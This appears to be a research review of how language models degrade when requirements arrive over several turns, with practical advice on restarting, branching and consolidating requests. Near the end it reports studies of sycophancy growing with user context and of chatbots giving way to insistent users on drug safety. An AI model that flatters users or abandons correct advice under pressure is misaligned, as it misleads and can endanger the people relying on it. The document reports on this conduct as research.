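| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chen, Chen and colleagues | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 |

On short programming tasks, the four mid-2026 models have nearly closed the gap. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost nothing, and the largest loss was nine points. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' recent work on conversational coding and coding agents may be the reason. The models have not made similar progress on the other three tasks.

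The database scores, however, are suspiciously similar. Three of the four models scored 42 or 43, as did two smaller open models, and the even smaller Qwen3-8B scored 38. Because these models differ so much in strength, the test itself may be partly responsible for holding their scores down. Some instructions may be hard to reassemble from their shards, or the last reply may often omit the query. The code results are therefore stronger evidence that models have improved than the database results are that they haven't.

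*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the other September test, covered five models and all six tasks. When instructions came in pieces, the average score fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna. Actions and databases again showed large losses in every model, while losses on code and maths varied by model. Summary scores were the most stable, but even strong models scored only about 30 on summaries in the original study, so there were few points to lose.

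Losses shouldn't be compared across tests, since GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original study but 19.3 in the six-task test. In the six-task test, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, about 30% less than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Luna lost about 30 points in Chen, Chen and colleagues' test, which shares four tasks with the six-task test. Even if Luna's whole loss in the six-task test came from those four tasks, it would average only about 21 points on them.

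None of these tests includes the leading models at the end of 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and no other sharded test of them has been found. The older figures are no substitute for one, because the loss on code fell from about 30% to almost nothing within roughly a year, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap. But a higher score on complete instructions has not reliably meant a smaller drop, so it would also be wrong to assume that the newest models are immune. A user can check by giving a model the same request once in pieces and once as a whole.

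### Users who change their minds

The study's simulated users never took anything back. Laban told The Decoder that people who change their minds mid-conversation would probably cause steeper drops in performance. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this with 414 of the study's instructions. In one example, a customer is buying four bags for $300 and then considers buying only two. The customer accepts the change in one version, making the correct total $150, and rejects it in another, leaving the correct total at $300. For comparison, a third version contains two clarifying questions that change nothing.

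| What happens during the conversation | Average score, eight models |
|---|---|
| The pieces arrive without interruption | 55.4 |
| The user asks two clarifying questions | 51.0 |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9 |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4 |

Laban was right about the direction, but the models lost only about one point more from the accepted change than from the clarifying questions. All these effects are small compared with the 36 points the models lost when the instruction was split up.

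Surprisingly, rejected changes did more harm than accepted ones. When a model failed a conversation after a rejected proposal but had completed it correctly without the interruption, its final reply contained the rejected proposal about 60% of the time. After an accepted change, the old requirement appeared in 31% of the new errors. The models seem to treat anything the user has mentioned as something the user wants. In a further experiment with four models, four rejected proposals in one conversation lowered accuracy by 21 points, while four rounds of clarification lowered it by 8.

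Abandoned ideas lower scores even when everything is in one message. The models averaged 91.7 when given a complete instruction, but 84.2 when the same message went on to propose a change and reject it. Users who think aloud about options should therefore leave out the discarded ones when they restate the request.

Some models had odd results that don't show in the averages. Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well after an accepted change as without one, but on code its score fell from 88 to 58 after the two harmless questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99 to 44 on code when the user accepted a change. In the coding tasks, the change affected only the function's name, and a program that used the wrong name failed even if it otherwise worked. A person would fix that in seconds, so the practical damage is smaller than these figures suggest.

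*TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes conversations in which the user keeps adding demands until they are no longer feasible. A model might recognize the limit at first, then gradually give way and produce a plan that ignores it. When the researchers put all the facts and limits into one message, the models were more likely to notice the mismatch and refuse or suggest something workable. The researchers chose cases that had failed consistently, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a lucky second attempt.

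### Real conversations, speech and creative work

Nobody yet knows how much worse the answers in people's own chats get when they explain a task in pieces. Real requests vary widely in how much they leave out. Earlier research that Laban and colleagues cite found slight and severe underspecification equally often in public chat logs. A sharded test also needs a complete instruction and a known correct answer, and ordinary conversations rarely have either.

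Researchers can instead have models continue real conversations and judge the replies. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) did this with sixteen models and counted undesirable behaviour such as flattery. GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0% of the checks, the second-lowest rate, behind Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on opening messages but eleventh over whole conversations, so here too, good first replies did not guarantee good later ones. The benchmark does not measure whether a model completed the user's task, and a polite, unflattering reply can still be wrong.

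*SCB* (2026) tested older voice models on spoken maths problems in the study's three settings. All four commercial systems scored lower in SHARDED than in CONCAT, by 5 to 25 points. GPT-4o Realtime did worst in FULL (70.0%), compared with 76.6% in SHARDED and 81.6% in CONCAT, which suggests that the original wording was harder to follow by ear than a list of short statements. Someone who dictates a long request may do better with several short sentences in one message than with one elaborate sentence.

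Creative work has not been tested this way. Laban and colleagues left it out because there is still no settled way to score it, and the later sharded tests described here covered only analytical tasks. Based on the three properties, some creative requests should be vulnerable. For example, changing a short story's narrator means revising every paragraph, while asking for another limerick doesn't affect the earlier ones. But a story has no single correct version, so a detail left over from an earlier draft may be harmless or even welcome.

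## Starting a new conversation

When a chat has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend opening a new one rather than continuing to correct the model, because another attempt may turn out better by chance and won't have the model's earlier mistakes in its context.

### A second attempt

Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Two tries both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they produce at least one correct answer 84% of the time. If the model instead always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its average is still 60%, but trying again doesn't help.

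Real models fall in between. In an appendix, Laban and colleagues describe a model that always solves three tasks out of ten, solves another five in 60% of runs, and never solves the last two. They think this mixture is closest to what they observed.

| How the model succeeds | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Always on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
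| The mixture | 60% | 72% | 77% |

In the mixture, half of the failures on the first try come from the two tasks the model can't do. A second try therefore succeeds in only 30% of the cases where the first failed, and a third succeeds in 17% of those that remain.

These gains also depend on the user recognising the better answer. A programmer can run two versions of a function and keep the one that works, but someone with two different summaries of a contract may not know which is right. A user who picks one of two answers at random will be right 60% of the time in all three cases, the same as with a single try.

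### Leaving the mistakes behind

The study's RECAP and CONCAT settings come close to comparing an old chat with a new one, since both gave the model the full request but only RECAP kept the earlier conversation. Across the four pass/fail tasks, the new chat scored higher by 17.9 points for GPT-4o-mini (84.4 against 66.5) and 14.3 for GPT-4o (90.9 against 76.6). The lists of requirements differed because RECAP repeated the simulated user's wording, while CONCAT used the original shards. But when the researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand, the simulated user had revealed shards one at a time and in full about 96% of the time, so the difference in wording is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

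A user who is thinking of restarting has already seen the conversation fail, so the more useful figure is the share of failures that each remedy fixes. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of SHARDED conversations. If the successful ones kept their scores, the recap fixed 17.5 of those 40.9 points, or 43% of the failures. The study didn't test restarting after a failure, but its results imply a minimum. Someone who gives the requirements in pieces and then restarts with the full list has one more chance than someone who begins with the list, who succeeds 90.9% of the time, and should do at least as well. Restarting should therefore fix at least 78% of the failures. For GPT-4o-mini, the recap fixed 32%, and a restart should fix at least 69%.

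Users about to recap everything they want may as well do it in a new conversation, since it takes the same amount of typing. Software can also reset conversations automatically. *ERGO* (2025) reports that doing so when the model's uncertainty jumps raised average performance by 56.6% over ordinary multi-turn chat.

None of these experiments followed real users who restarted. Laban and colleagues mention users of the coding tool Cursor who recommend opening new chats as often as possible, and Huang and colleagues found people in public chat logs who had given up on one conversation and begun another. Nobody has measured how much restarting improves the answers such users get.

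*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the case for removing the model's replies as an inequality:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t)$$

According to the paper, a model is on average less likely to answer correctly when it is given its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. The paper cites Huang and colleagues as confirmation. Their results on maths problems that arrive in pieces support the claim, but when they hid the model's earlier replies in real conversations, the quality of the answers fell slightly. So restarting is a remedy for a conversation that has gone wrong, and there is little reason to do it routinely when a chat is going well.

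### What a restart costs

The old conversation usually contains useful material too. In one real conversation that Huang and colleagues studied, a user asked for references to support a text and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. No one could tell which reference the user meant without seeing the model's earlier reply.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much of a conversation a model needs. When it received only the user's latest message, the quality of its answers dropped substantially. When it received all the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each earlier reply, its answers were often as good as with the full conversation, or better. Someone who restarts should therefore include their requirements and a brief note of any results they still need, since pasting in only the last question is likely to make the answers worse.

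Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, measured how losing information prolongs a guessing game. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked yes/no questions to work out which animal, food, object or place the user had in mind. After it failed, restarting took another 41.8 questions and guesses on average, because the model kept only the fact that its guess was wrong. Checking its earlier conclusions with the user in random order took only 21.9.

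The result was different when the user had to specify something like a cheap hotel in the east of a city. Restarting then took 3.2 steps and random checking 3.5, probably because the model could ask directly for the price range or the area. A method that estimates which answer the model had misunderstood did better than either in both experiments. Restarting takes little effort when the user can restate everything important in a few sentences. It takes much more when the information has come out through a long series of questions, as it might when diagnosing a fault in a car.

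A model that misread an ambiguous sentence may misread it again in a new chat. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* describes a related problem in systems that answer questions from documents. Some of them did worse when a question was reworded as a set of clues, even when all the clues were in one message. Pasting the same clues into a new chat would not help with those systems, so the user would have to write a clearer question. In other systems, putting the conversation into one message restored all of the lost performance.

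Some chatbots have a memory feature that brings details from earlier conversations into new ones, which can include wrong assumptions. Users who want a clean start can check what the product has saved about them or turn the feature off.

Coding agents have a similar feature. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, reads a project's instructions from files named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. This saves the user from repeating them, but an outdated instruction is also loaded each time until somebody changes the file.

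Restarting an agent also leaves its work in place. If the agent has written faulty code into a project, it will find that code when it reads the files in the new session. The user has to undo the changes as well as close the conversation.

### Editing an earlier message

Many chatbots let users return to an earlier point in a conversation instead of starting a new one. In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) describe how users of ChatGPT and Claude can edit any of their earlier messages, which creates a new branch of the conversation. Gemini users can edit only their latest message. In a new branch, the model receives the edited message and everything before it, but nothing that came after it.

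The safest message to edit is the one just before the first reply that went wrong, because editing a later message leaves that reply in the context. In the snowball problem, the model may guess at missing details from its first reply onwards. If the user rewrites the first message to include all five facts, the model receives one complete request and none of its earlier replies, much as in CONCAT. If the user edits the fourth message instead, the first three replies stay in the context, along with any guesses they contain.

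Few people seem to start a new conversation when a chatbot makes a mistake. Barry and Hines asked seventeen people, fifteen of them researchers or software and data specialists, how they usually correct a chatbot, and let them choose more than one answer. Sixteen send a follow-up message, which leaves the mistake in the context. Twelve copy an earlier prompt and send a changed version, six edit the earlier message, and four start a new chat.

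Barry and Hines consider branches inadequate because users have to manage several threads and outdated text from before the branch point remains. They built a prototype in which the user describes a change and a model rewrites the whole conversation to match. In one of their tasks, the user asks about Ireland's economic output in 2021 and then realises they meant Iceland in 2022. In an ordinary chat with two follow-up corrections, 56% of the text referred to the wrong country or year, compared with none in the prototype's version.

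Participants found the rewritten conversations clearer and were less inclined to start again, but some worried about losing useful material. The study measured their opinions, not whether the model's later answers were more accurate.

Branches are also useful for side questions. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) tested this with a system called ContextBranch on 30 invented programming scenarios. In each, a developer explained a problem, discussed three unrelated topics and then asked a final question about the original problem. GPT-4 answered this question once with the whole conversation in its context and once with the digressions on separate branches. Branching shortened the context by 58%, from 31 messages to 13, and raised answer quality by 2.5%, from 8.46 to 8.67 out of 10.

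The improvement came mostly from better focus and better use of the earlier discussion. Accuracy hardly changed (9.03 against 9.07). Twenty scenarios improved, nine stayed the same and one got slightly worse. The largest gain was 13%, in two scenarios. In one of them, the developer wanted a simple first step for tidying a 600-line file, but the answer in the unbranched chat strayed into database migration and live notifications, two of the side topics.

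The evidence is limited, since GPT-4 also judged the answers and no developers took part. The digressions were irrelevant but not wrong, so we can learn little from the experiment about recovering from a mistake. In some of the scenarios with no improvement, the final question restated everything the model needed, so people whose chatbot has no branches may be able to protect against digressions just as well by asking a self-contained question.

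### What the makers of coding tools advise

Companies that make coding tools have published their own rules for when to start a new conversation. Most of the advice in Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code is based on the fact that the agent's performance falls as its context fills with messages, files and command output. The context fills quickly, since a single debugging session can add tens of thousands of tokens, and the agent may stop following earlier instructions. This problem comes from long inputs and can occur even if the user's first message was complete.

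An unofficial guide to the same tool, also called *Best Practices*, recommends starting a new conversation after two failed corrections. It also explains the command "/rewind", which restores an earlier state of both the conversation and the code. *Claude Code Tips and Best Practices*, on a personal blog, gives the same limit of two failed corrections and also recommends clearing the conversation between unrelated tasks.

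MuleSoft's *Best Practices for Connector Builder*, written for people who use Cursor to connect business software, warns that most models begin to lose context after about ten interactions. The Microsoft–Salesforce study doesn't support a limit of ten, since the models it tested typically got lost within about five messages. MuleSoft gives sounder advice for when the agent introduces an error, which is to restore a saved version rather than ask the agent to undo its own work.

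*Cursor Agent Workflows*, a third-party guide, suggests continuing a conversation while the agent is improving the same feature or debugging code it has just written, and treats the completion of a unit of work as a natural break. This is reasonable as long as the fixes succeed. When they don't, the agent is working from its own faulty code, so continuing in the same conversation is a poor choice.

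The most practical instructions come from *When to start fresh*, in the documentation for Workshop, another coding tool. It lists two warning signs: error messages that pile up and an agent that seems to be going in circles. Before leaving the conversation, users should save any working code and write down what they have learned, including failed approaches. They should then open the new one with a short summary and point the agent to the relevant files. Workshop's sample message states which part of the application works, which part doesn't and where to look.

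It is probably safer to state the lesson from each failed approach as a requirement than to describe the approach itself. For instance, a user can write "the function must accept empty lists" without mentioning the version that crashed. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that models did worse when a complete request also mentioned an idea the user had rejected. They didn't test failed code, but describing it could have the same effect.

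### When to restart

Huang and colleagues found at least one reply contaminated by earlier ones in 59 of 150 real conversations with GPT-5.2. The most common fault was that the model followed its earlier answer instead of the user's new instruction. Reused code that no longer fitted came next, followed by false facts that the model had introduced itself. A user can notice all of these without knowing how the model works. The following signs suggest that a new chat, or a branch from before the trouble began, is worth the effort:

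- The model agrees with a correction, but the old detail is still there or returns later.
- A second correction of the same fault fails, or the answers alternate between two wrong versions.
- The reply relies on a name, figure or setting that the user never supplied.
- The model repeats the previous kind of answer when the user has asked for something else. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the user asked a model to reflect on some code, and it wrote another version of the code.
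- Something that used to work has stopped working.

The last sign is especially important in programming. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, through eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs were the most likely to break something. Newer models may break less, since several now lose almost no accuracy when a short programming task is given in pieces. But relying on a later turn to repair the damage is still risky, so the last working version is a better starting point than the latest one.

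Two failed corrections is a sensible limit before restarting a long coding session, since a restart takes some preparation. For a request that fits in one paragraph, one failed correction is enough, because starting a new chat takes almost no effort. A single mistake that the model fixes when asked is no reason to restart, and neither is the length of a chat whose questions are mostly unrelated.

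Repeated restarts soon stop helping. In the study, models were about half as unreliable when given complete instructions as when given them in pieces, so a complete request that has failed in two new chats will probably fail in a third. The request may be missing something, or the task may be too hard for the model, so rewriting the request or trying a different model will help more than another restart.

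## Putting every requirement into one message

The advice to put every requirement into one message applies when starting any task, as well as when restarting one in a new chat. Most of the evidence for it comes from the study's CONCAT setting, in which the model received all the shards in one message.

### A plain list is nearly as good as a polished instruction

The CONCAT lists read like notes. In one database task, the original instruction is a one-sentence request for the names of stores with more products than the average store. The list version begins with the goal of finding large stores, then adds that size could be judged by the number of products, then defines "large", and ends with a note that only the names are needed. With lists like this, the models in Laban and colleagues' study kept 95.1% of their FULL score, compared with 61% in SHARDED. Their average unreliability rose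 only from 24 to 26.

Leaving a requirement out until later therefore does more harm than plain wording. But the items on these lists were clear, so this result doesn't rule out harm from vague wording.

The smallest models were more sensitive to the rewording. OLMo-2-13B kept 86.5% of its score, and Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku each kept 91.6%. Someone who runs a small model on their own computer should phrase requests more carefully than someone who uses a leading chatbot.

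The type of task mattered too. The table averages the models' scores in CONCAT and SHARDED as a percentage of their FULL scores.

| Task | All shards in one list | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 102% | 70% |
| Math | 99% | 69% |
| Actions | 99% | 56% |
| Summary | 94% | 60% |
| Database | 91% | 41% |
| Code | 89% | 71% |

On code, more than a third of the loss in SHARDED also occurred with the list alone. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 72.0 to 52.7 with the list, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 97.4 to 95.7. This may be because many of the original code instructions gave the exact first line of the function, whereas the shards described the function in ordinary sentences. Users can write most of a request informally, but it is safer to paste function names, column headings and error messages exactly.

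### How much a second message costs

Laban and colleagues also tested whether the number of messages matters. They took 31 code, maths and caption instructions, each split into eight shards, and had GPT-4o merge the shards into seven messages, then six, and so on down to two. With the original eight messages and the one-message list, this gave eight versions of each task. Two models attempted each version ten times. The table shows their near-worst and near-best scores (the 10th and 90th percentiles) and the gap between them.

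| Messages | GPT-4o, range | GPT-4o, unreliability | GPT-4o-mini, range | GPT-4o-mini, unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81–100 | 19 | 58–90 | 32 |
| 2 | 38–87 | 49 | 23–68 | 45 |
| 3 | 45–91 | 46 | 13–77 | 65 |
| 4 | 26–91 | 65 | 16–74 | 58 |
| 5 | 29–94 | 65 | 13–65 | 53 |
| 6 | 26–87 | 62 | 10–68 | 59 |
| 7 | 23–90 | 68 | 10–65 | 56 |
| 8 | 19–90 | 71 | 13–69 | 56 |

Splitting a request into two messages instead of one lowered GPT-4o's near-worst score from 81 to 38. The researchers conclude that once a request is split, the number of messages hardly matters. That fits the results for GPT-4o-mini from three messages onwards, but GPT-4o was noticeably more reliable with two or three messages than with four or more.

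Small differences in the table mean little. On a pass/fail task, a single instruction that goes from one failed run to two adds about 3 points to the average unreliability of 31 instructions. It would take about ten such changes to produce the jump from 19 to 49, so that jump is unlikely to be noise. But these instructions were unusually complex, so forgetting a detail in a simple request probably does less harm.

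Newer models handle some kinds of additions better. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulates users who add details, change them or move on to a related task. In the simplest version, the user adds details in two follow-up messages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved from one complete message, then the percentage solved when details were added in follow-up messages.

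| Task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 98 → 97 | 99 → 96 |
| Database queries | 72 → 72 | 80 → 76 |
| Searching for hard-to-find facts | 49 → 45 | 65 → 46 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 72 → 50 | 86 → 80 |

The database result is surprising, because the mid-2026 models in the sharded tests lost about half of their database scores. Two differences in the set-up might explain it. In Tack and colleagues' conversations, the user's description of the task already covered what the query should return and how to sort and group it, so only the filters could arrive later. The follow-ups also began with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which made it clear that the user was adding to the request. Neither study tested these differences separately, but they suggest that it helps to state the whole goal at the start and to introduce any late detail as an addition.

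Spreading requirements over several messages is riskier when the model has to search or work on a large program. GPT-5.5's score fell by 19 points on search questions. GPT-5.1's score fell by 22 points on software tasks, although the sample had only 50 tasks and the model tended to use up its allowance of tool calls in the longer conversations.

Changing a detail twice lowered GPT-5.5's score by no more than 4 points on any of the four tasks. Moving to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table in the same city on the same date, lowered it more. After two such moves, GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0 to 87.5 on maths and from 80 to 65 on databases. When the researchers restated the full request at every turn, the database score rose to 75, still below the 80 for a single message. It is therefore better to write a complete message for each new task, even if most of the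 details are already in the conversation.

One complete message also seems to help more when the task is hard. Some of the database questions came with a hint that explained specialist terms. Tack and colleagues found that removing the hint lowered GPT-5.5's score by 3.6% when the whole request came in one message and by 9.0% when the request developed over a conversation.

### Letting the model write the list

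Laban and colleagues suggest that a user who notices the model is lost can write "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the answer into a new conversation. This is less tedious than scrolling back through the chat to collect the requirements. The Decoder repeated the advice in February.

The CONCAT result only partly supports this shortcut. It shows that models do well when given a complete list of requirements, but those lists came from shards that people had checked. The shortcut uses a list written by a model that has just lost track of the task.

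Models can still often state what the user wants. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to describe the user's current request after each turn of its maths conversations, and another model judged the descriptions. They were right 98% of the time when the user had added details twice and 96% when the user had changed details twice, but only 82% after the user had moved to a related task twice. So a summary of a short chat about one task is usually a good draft, but after two changes of task, nearly one in five summaries may describe the wrong request.

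A more common problem may be that a model's summary includes details the user never gave. In one of Laban and colleagues' conversations, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Before the user has named any pastries, the model invents four, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, with a calorie count for each. The user then explains that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that the normal ones have 600 and 450 calories. The correct total is 85,000 calories, with 40,000 from the rolls and 45,000 from the muffins. Three messages after inventing the croissant, the model is still adjusting its calories, and it ends up giving the total for the muffins alone. If the user had asked this model for a summary, it could easily have included the croissant.

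Stronger models make additions that are harder to notice. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) had language models rewrite ineffective prompts from real chatbot conversations. The rewritten prompts got better responses, especially in longer conversations, where the model had more evidence of what the user needed. But the models also filled gaps with plausible assumptions about the user's goals, often because they had to. These assumptions are harder to spot in a summary, where they look like any other requirement. If the user pastes the summary into a new chat, the next model can't distinguish them from what the user asked for.

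Liu and colleagues tested summaries with GPT-4o-mini and compared them with the requests that their rewriting model produced.

| What GPT-4o-mini worked from | Code | Database | Actions | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request in pieces | 51.4 | 52.5 | 45.5 | 64.9 | 53.6 |
| A summary | 57.1 | 44.9 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 54.7 |
| A rewritten request | 66.9 | 65.3 | 85.7 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
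| The complete instruction | 74.2 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

Summarising barely changed the average score. It helped on code and actions but lowered the database score by 7.6 points. Liu and colleagues call it a "naive summarization method" and don't explain what the summaries contained or whether the model could still see the old conversation. If it could, its earlier mistakes were still in the context, so we can't learn much from the test about pasting a summary into a new chat. If it couldn't, the summaries must have lost or distorted some requirements. Either way, the result is a reason to read a summary before using it, but it doesn't measure how well Laban and colleagues' shortcut works.

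The rewritten requests recovered about 60% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. The rewriting model followed rules that another model had derived from a few pairs of examples, each matching a failed conversation with a complete request that had worked. Software can do this automatically, as *ERGO* also does by turning the user's messages into one prompt for a fresh copy of the model. Several of the rules are just as useful to someone typing by hand. They tell the model to take details only from the user, to ignore its own replies and speculative examples, and to keep only what the user finally decided. A more careful version of the consolidation request might read:

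> Write out everything I have asked for as one complete request that I can paste into a new chat. Use only what I wrote or clearly agreed to, and leave out your other answers and suggestions. Where I changed my mind, keep only my latest decision. Put anything I haven't decided in a separate list. Don't carry out the request yet.

This wording is untested, and a model may still let an assumption through, so the user has to check the result.

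### Checking the list

The check takes a minute or two for most requests:

1. Compare each item with your own messages, and delete anything you neither wrote nor accepted.
2. Remove requests you have since replaced, and look for other items that depended on them. Don't mention the old version at all.
3. Mark whatever is still undecided. Either decide now or tell the model how to handle it.
4. Read the list as if you had never seen the old chat. Phrases such as "the second option" or "same as before" will mean nothing in a new one.

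Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants a spreadsheet to calculate delivery charges and explains this in five messages.

| Message | What the owner wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 | I need a spreadsheet formula for our delivery charges. |
| 2 | Delivery is £5 for orders under £50 and free from £50. |
| 3 | Orders to the Highlands cost £4 more. |
| 4 | Actually, let's start free delivery at £60. |
| 5 | It's for Google Sheets. Totals are in column B and regions in column C, from row 2. |

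The model has given a new formula after every message, and the owner no longer trusts any of them. When the owner asks it to combine the requirements, it writes that delivery costs £5 for orders under £50 and is free for orders of £60 or more, "including to the Highlands", and that charges should be rounded to the nearest pound.

The owner never mentioned rounding, so that goes. The change of mind in the fourth message has reached only half of the rule, which leaves orders between £50 and £60 without a price. And the owner never said whether the Highlands surcharge applies when delivery is otherwise free. The model assumed that it doesn't, but the owner decides that it should. The message for the new chat then reads:

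> Write a Google Sheets formula for the delivery charge on an order. Order totals are in column B and regions are in column C, starting in row 2. Delivery costs £5 for orders under £60 and is free for orders of £60 or more. Orders with "Highlands" in column C cost £4 extra to deliver, even if delivery is otherwise free. For example, delivery to the Highlands should cost £9 for a £55 order and £4 for a £70 order.

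The two examples test for the most likely mistakes. A formula that still used the old limit of £50 would charge £4 for the £55 order instead of £9. A formula that dropped the surcharge on free deliveries would charge nothing for the £70 order. The owner can type both orders into the spreadsheet to check whether the formula is right.

If the owner couldn't decide about the surcharge, the third rule could instead read, "Orders under £60 to the Highlands cost £4 extra. I haven't decided whether larger orders do too, so give me a formula for each case." The owner would then have to remove the second example, because it is based on one answer.

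### When the user doesn't know the requirements yet

People often can't put every requirement into one message, because they find out what they want by talking. The shop owner might never have thought about free delivery to the Highlands without seeing a draft that got it wrong. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) argues that users often start a task without fully formed goals and discover them by trying things out, while developers mostly train models to carry out instructions or ask for missing ones. The paper proposes training models to help users work out what they want, and reports gains with both real and simulated users. Laban and colleagues also count helping people define and refine their needs among a chatbot's main attractions.

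Users can keep this benefit by exploring in one conversation and getting the result in another. In the first, they can ask for rough versions, compare options, change their minds and ask what else the model would need to know. Wrong guesses do less harm there because nobody will use the drafts, and they can even reveal requirements the user had forgotten. Once the user has made the main decisions, they write or check the complete message and send it in a new chat.

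Exploring ideas with the model can change the list of requirements. If the model suggested sorting the orders by region and the user liked the idea, it belongs on the list. Suggestions that the user never responded to do not. The final message should also describe any part of a draft that the user wants to keep, or include it word for word.

Users will sometimes think of something to add or change after seeing the finished version. Keeping the complete message in a separate document lets them edit the relevant line and send the whole message again in a new chat. For a small addition to a simple request, a follow-up message is probably fine, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did only slightly worse on maths and database tasks when details arrived late.

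None of the experiments tested this two-conversation routine with real users, so its practical benefit is unknown. It isn't worth the trouble for a birthday message or a quick question, where the user can see at a glance whether the answer will do. It makes more sense for a formula that will be used to price every order or a report that other people will rely on, because a leftover assumption can go unnoticed for months.

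## Checking critical information from a long conversation

The Microsoft–Salesforce study only indirectly supports the press's warning not to rely on a long chat for critical information. It didn't test medical, legal or financial advice, so evidence on whether the warning applies there has to come from other research, most of which is about medicine.

That research concerns three risks. Suppose someone mentions early in a long chat that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks many messages later which painkiller to buy. The chatbot may overlook the early message and suggest ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin. It may advise against ibuprofen at first but give way when the user insists that ibuprofen has always been fine. Or it may get a fact wrong, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol, which could happen just as easily in its first reply. Starting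 a new chat can help with the first two problems, but it does little about an error the model would make in any conversation.

### Diagnosis when the facts arrive in pieces

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the sharding method to medicine by splitting 1,035 written cases into pieces and giving them to eleven models. In one setting, the models saw the multiple-choice question first and were told to wait until they had enough information. In the other, they saw the question only after the last piece. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 600 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions.

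| Model | Whole case in one message | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| Med42-v2-70B, a medical model | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |

Despite being told to wait, the models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. The two commercial models eventually corrected nearly all of their early mistakes, so the main danger with them is that a user stops reading at the first answer. The question-first scores exclude cases that a model never answered, which made up 22% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The medical model recovered less from its early mistakes. Striking facts such as laboratory results made early answers more likely, and delaying them avoided a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3%. It therefore makes sense to give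 all the facts, including test results, before asking the question.

Answer options make it easier to recover, because the right diagnosis is always listed. *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of seven models on five sets of medical questions, found lower accuracy without them. Scores also fall when the model has to get the facts by questioning a patient. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models diagnosed about half as many cases correctly in conversation as they did from a single written record, a drop of 13 to 39 points. The best reached only 42%. But a model can miss a diagnosis because it never asked about a symptom, so these results don't show how often models overlook something the user has already said. Fang, Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring that, and the strong models in their test lost little by the final answer.

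### Growing agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency increases when a model has a record of its user. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation.

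The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from a web forum whose members had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no context, with a participant's whole conversation, or with a short profile of the participant drawn from that conversation, like those kept by chatbots with memory. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the poster had done anything wrong.

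| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

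Jain and colleagues compared replies with and without context but did not track how agreement changed as a chat grew. Penn State's press release, *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, nevertheless attributes the increase in agreement to long conversations. For three of the five models, a short user profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation. The researchers suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply may matter more than the context itself. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable even after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user.

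The finding about the profile matters more to anyone checking an answer, because a chatbot with memory turned on may still have the profile in a new chat.

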